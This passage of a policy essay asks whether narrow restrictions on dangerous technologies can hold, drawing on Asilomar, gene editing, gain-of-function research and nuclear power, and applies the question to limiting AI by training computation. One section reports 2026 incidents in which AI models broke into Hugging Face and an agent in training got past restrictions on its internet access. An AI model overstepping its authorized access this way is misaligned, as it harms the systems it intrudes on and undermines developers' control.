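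| Share of safe bundle lost (k) | Nobody evades (e = 0) | e = 10% | e = 30% | e = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.018 | +0.013 | +0.004 | −0.006 |
| 20% | +0.014 | +0.010 | 0 | −0.010 |
| 50% | +0.009 | +0.004 | −0.005 | −0.015 |

Every entry is better than −0.03, the value of letting everything go ahead. Where an entry is negative, a general halt would be better still, since it would be worth 0 if nobody evaded it. Von Neumann's first two reasons imply a high k, and his third implies a high e, but how high each one is has to be estimated from the historical record.

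### Restricting experiments while the science continues

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, most of those doing this work were biochemists, who had less experience with biological hazards than microbiologists. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments until a conference could assess the risks. Scientists generally complied, though no law required them to.

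The conference at Asilomar, California, ended the pause in February 1975, after about seven months. The participants agreed that every experiment should be designed with containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. They advised against a few experiments altogether. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in issuing guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. NIH relaxed its rules within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

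Some scientists had expected precautions to hold back research considerably. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier Asilomar meeting that they would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer. He thought "it behooves us to accept some risk". The delay turned out to be modest. Bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978, and regulators approved it for patients in 1982. Some researchers evaded the rules. In 1977 a San Francisco group working on insulin used a biological component that NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results. Private companies had no legal duty to follow the rules, though most said they would.

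Asilomar is a good answer to the argument from shared knowledge, because the participants regulated how people did experiments and the knowledge could keep growing. It is weaker evidence that anyone can maintain a permanent ban, because the pause was short and most of the danger proved small. The scientists also had a motive for acting first. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's recollection that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Researchers who write rules to protect their own field may make them easy to obey.

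Asilomar did not bind governments either. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, compare it with the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later. Individual scientists organized the conference, whereas the convention was a treaty organized by states, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in December 2024 want to stop work on creating them before anyone succeeds, but would leave most related research alone. The danger comes from a complete living organism, and separate mirror-image molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. So far the restriction is only a request to researchers and funders. Researchers give up little by complying, since the scientists thought that making such an organism was at least a decade away. They also have little reason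 to cheat, because the bacteria could kill the people who made them. The main unsettled question is how far short of a living cell the work should stop. Two years of restraint is weak evidence that the restriction will hold, because nobody can make the bacteria yet, but von Neumann's reasons seem to have less force here than in any other case.

### Tools with good and bad uses

Many governments distinguish between two uses of gene editing. Doctors can use it to correct cells in a patient with sickle-cell disease without changing what the patient's children inherit. The same tool could alter an embryo, whose descendants would inherit the change. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering trials that involve heritable changes. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo,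 and that none expressly allowed it.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a court sent him to prison for three years. The restriction did not hold completely, but few others appear to have tried, while gene-editing treatments for patients went ahead. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, points out that countries have barely pursued genetic modification of people, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. Their restraint may not last, since in 2025 an American company raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

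Laboratories also buy made-to-order DNA from a shared set of companies, which can check customers and compare orders with the genes of dangerous organisms. A group of these companies has done so voluntarily since 2009 and says its members account for about 80% of the market. In 2024 the American government told researchers with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 an executive order required officials to replace those rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

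Screening prevents almost no useful research, so k is close to zero. The problem is that buyers can evade it. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed test orders that screening should have caught, 36 of 38 companies filled them. This result is damning for voluntary screening but not for screening in general, because governments could require every supplier to screen orders and test the suppliers regularly, as they test airport security.

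The hardest biological case is research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to learn how to resist them. In 2011 two teams with NIH funding announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread between mammals. They wanted to find out how easily the virus could become a worse threat naturally. Estimates of the share of infected people H5N1 kills range from 1% to 60% (Rozell, 2020, *Dangerous Science*). An American advisory board recommended leaving the methods out of the published papers. The Dutch government demanded that one team apply for an export licence, then granted the licence within days. A World Health Organization panel favoured full publication. The American board then reversed its recommendation, which critics saw as giving in to pressure from scientists.

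The restrictions that followed were looser or shorter than their supporters wanted:

- In January 2012 leading influenza laboratories agreed to pause this work. The pause was voluntary and lasted about a year.
- In October 2014 the American government stopped funding new experiments likely to make influenza and two coronavirus diseases more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and substituted a review, which examined only a handful of projects over the next few years.
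- In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they had written a new policy. He also ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal money for life sciences for up to five years. The deadline for the new policy passed in September 2025 without one.

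Defining which research to restrict has been difficult. The 2014 pause initially caught projects meant to help develop treatments, and NIH had to exempt several. After the 2025 order, NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Yet a narrower definition may let dangerous work through, and scientists still dispute whether research on bat viruses in Wuhan, which NIH partly funded, should have been covered. Funding rules also don't apply to laboratories that take no American government money.

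Von Neumann's second reason is most convincing here, because a single experiment can be both useful and dangerous. But these experiments are a tiny part of virology, and neither pause stopped the rest of it. A government that banned too many of them would lose some knowledge about future pandemics, but not vaccines, antibiotics or cancer drugs.

### Temptation and rivals

Efforts to restrict nuclear weapons while allowing nuclear power have had mixed results. Reactors and bombs share knowledge and equipment. India used a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes to make material for its first nuclear test in 1974, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty before testing a bomb. Even so, about thirty countries generate nuclear power and only nine have nuclear weapons. International inspectors check materials and facilities, which are much easier to find than knowledge.

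Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) reports that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, as well as radiological weapons and Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. It argues that such cases are easy to overlook because unbuilt weapons leave little behind except documents. That is probably true, but states also gave up many projects because of cost, technical failure or quarrels between departments, and those cases are weaker evidence that people can resist a technology they want.

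Von Neumann's prediction about the climate is a better test. He expected people to be able to change the climate deliberately within a few decades, and thought that once such possibilities existed "they will be exploited". AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that reflecting sunlight could limit global warming at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. No country has tried it on a scale that would affect the climate, and opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments. But the scientists' taboo on discussing the subject was fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold.

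Grace lists many other technologies that people could have pursued further but did not, often because of worries about safety or ethics. They include human cloning, nuclear power and several kinds of medical research. She thinks people make "real choices about technology" and that the opposing economic pressures are weaker than most people assume. She also objects to treating any pressure as irresistible, as if a temporary delay were worthless. Countries don't always need a treaty to coordinate. Many may reach the same rule separately because scientists, officials and the public share a view of what is unacceptable.

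Most of the evidence behind this list is thin. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* separates three cases its researchers have investigated, listed below, from a longer set they consider only plausible.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the climate deliberately | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and campaigners |
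| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Laws, safety rules and public opposition |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during covid | Ethics boards |

These sums are large, but much of the gain would have gone to the public. A drug company could not have collected the value of every life saved by an earlier vaccine, so it may never have been strongly tempted. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show resistance to temptation. The table also shows that people can restrain the wrong technologies for decades. Regulators have a reason to do so, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something good.

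#### The claim that profitable technology always arrives

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take the opposite view. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not keep it from the valley floor. They work for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs, and the essay ends with an invitation to apply for work there.

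Some people argue that inventions appear soon after they become possible, often from several people at once. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed documents for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Separate civilizations also developed writing, irrigation and metalworking independently.

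A list of simultaneous inventions is good evidence that one inventor's refusal achieves little. It is much weaker evidence about what a society can forbid, because it includes only things that people did invent and doesn't show how many possible inventions nobody pursued.

Their second argument is better. It is easy to give up a technology that has good substitutes, as nuclear power has, so the real test is whether people can restrict one that gives a quick and overwhelming advantage. American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within about five years as the software spread online. They accept that human cloning appears to be a counterexample, but reply that it would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage, and that people have had only about one generation to try it.

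Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as support, but these fit their theory less well. Many countries that could have built this uniquely powerful weapon decided not to, although some relied on an ally's weapons instead. Encryption is a poor guide to technologies that need rare materials or huge factories, because anyone can copy software at almost no cost. Barnett and colleagues also concede that delay and regulation may be possible, which matters a great deal to people who want only enough time for safety research. Still, restraint has worked least well where cheating brings a quick military or commercial advantage, and advanced AI seems likely to offer both.

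### Why AI is harder to separate

AI is a general-purpose technology, so one system can do many kinds of work. Developers use similar methods to build systems that translate, write software and help design drugs, and those methods may also lead to superintelligence. A model that finds software flaws for the owner to repair can also find them for a thief. Governments separated the good uses of gene editing from the bad, but that approach does not work for loss of control, because the danger comes from the AI system itself even when its user's purpose is harmless. The nearest parallel is the proposal to stop research short of creating a living mirror bacterium, but nobody knows at what level of ability an AI system would become uncontrollable.

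Verfassungsblog notes that restraint was easier when a technology needed long development before it produced anything profitable. AI, by contrast, has made money at many stages of its development. AI Impacts adds that inspectors can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction, while a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. A failure to enforce restrictions could also be much more serious with AI, because a single system might endanger everybody, whereas two badly run power plants are only about twice as dangerous as one. A restriction as effective as those on nuclear power might therefore be inadequate for AI.

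The physical needs of advanced AI make it easier to restrict. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a ban need not be very invasive, because the most advanced systems require extraordinary numbers of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Governments could limit how much computation developers use to train any one model, and perhaps how fast the finished model runs.

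Such a limit could leave present uses almost untouched at first. European law already imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed less than a thousandth of that. Companies could also keep running their existing chatbots. People would lose improvements in general assistants and any medicine or science that depended on those improvements. If the greatest benefits of AI require superintelligence, as Bostrom assumes, then k is small for present uses and large for future ones.

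A fixed limit would also become easier to evade. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.6 × 10^24 in four years. At $2 an hour for a leading chip, the cost would fall from roughly $140 million to $2 million, which far more groups could afford. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would gradually restrict harmless systems too, or use the delay to find another form of protection. A limit on computation is therefore much better suited to delaying dangerous systems for several years than to banning them permanently.

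Rival countries would also have to accept the restrictions. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the same supplement, accepts that some governments might be reckless enough to continue. It calls for strict monitoring and enforcement, with the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing the biological weapons treaty, so how countries would verify a promise matters as well as whether they would make one. Large data centres are easier to find than hidden laboratories, but cheating on an AI ban might bring a greater advantage.

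#### The pauses and the accord of 2026

Companies restricted some of their own AI work in 2026. In August, after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

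OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, after an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access. It covered training, testing and tool use by the company's most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model planned for public release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests.

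These pauses show that a company can stop particular kinds of AI work despite competition, and without stopping the rest. But a firm has ordinary commercial reasons to repair a product that breaks into other people's computers. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, and each acted only after something had gone wrong. Not all their rivals waited. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic had already dropped a promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, which is almost exactly the problem von Neumann described.

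On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. Its reported terms provide for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Still, it commits competitors to the same promises, as Asilomar did for biologists, and it could become stronger. NIH made the Asilomar recommendations conditions for grants within a year and a half. But the reported terms do not limit how capable the companies' systems may be, and no Chinese company signed. A better test of the accord will come if an auditor objects to a profitable release and the company has to decide whether to go ahead anyway.

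### When restrictions have held

Restrictions have lasted longest where cheating brought little advantage. This was true of human cloning and of CFCs once manufacturers had substitutes, and seems true of mirror bacteria. Restrictions have also worked better when inspectors could control something scarce, such as enriched uranium, than when inspectors had to control information. Agreement among the people who do the work helps, because they can recognise a violation that an official would miss. The rule also has to describe something others can recognise. "Do not start a pregnancy with an edited embryo" is much clearer than "do not do dangerous research on viruses".

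No case had all these advantages, and restrictions often failed where a government secretly wanted what was forbidden. Scarce chips make advanced AI easier to restrict, but the rewards for cheating are large, researchers disagree, and there is no agreed point at which a system becomes too dangerous. A delay of a few years is therefore plausible if the United States and China both want it. A lasting ban would be much harder, and would probably require a general belief that superintelligence would kill its makers too. Grace notes that people who believed this would have no more reason to build it than to build any other useless machine.

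Someone who opposes all technological progress may see these difficulties as a reason for a general halt, which would spare officials from deciding which research was dangerous. But officials would still have to decide what counted as invention, which could include a farmer's new way of storing grain or a mechanic's improved repair. They would also have to watch far more people than if they restricted only some technologies. UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers in 2018, while only a few companies can train the most advanced AI, and few laboratories try to make pathogens more dangerous.

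A general halt would also create a stronger motive to cheat, because a country that kept inventing while others stopped would have the same advantage as Kaczynski's reckless forest kingdoms. Most people would not want to report a neighbour for working on a cancer drug. Von Neumann's argument that only a nearly perfect world authority could enforce a ban therefore applies more strongly to a general halt than to a narrow restriction.

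The formula for restricting one bundle of inventions can also be used to make a fairer comparison with a general halt that is imperfectly enforced. If a share h of the dangerous bundle gets through the halt, and the halt prevents everything else, it is worth −0.048 × h instead of 0. If a targeted restriction loses 20% of the safe bundle, the halt is better only when the share of the dangerous bundle it lets through is at least 30 percentage points smaller. If half of the dangerous work would escape a targeted restriction, a general halt would have to keep the escape below 20% while also policing all other work.
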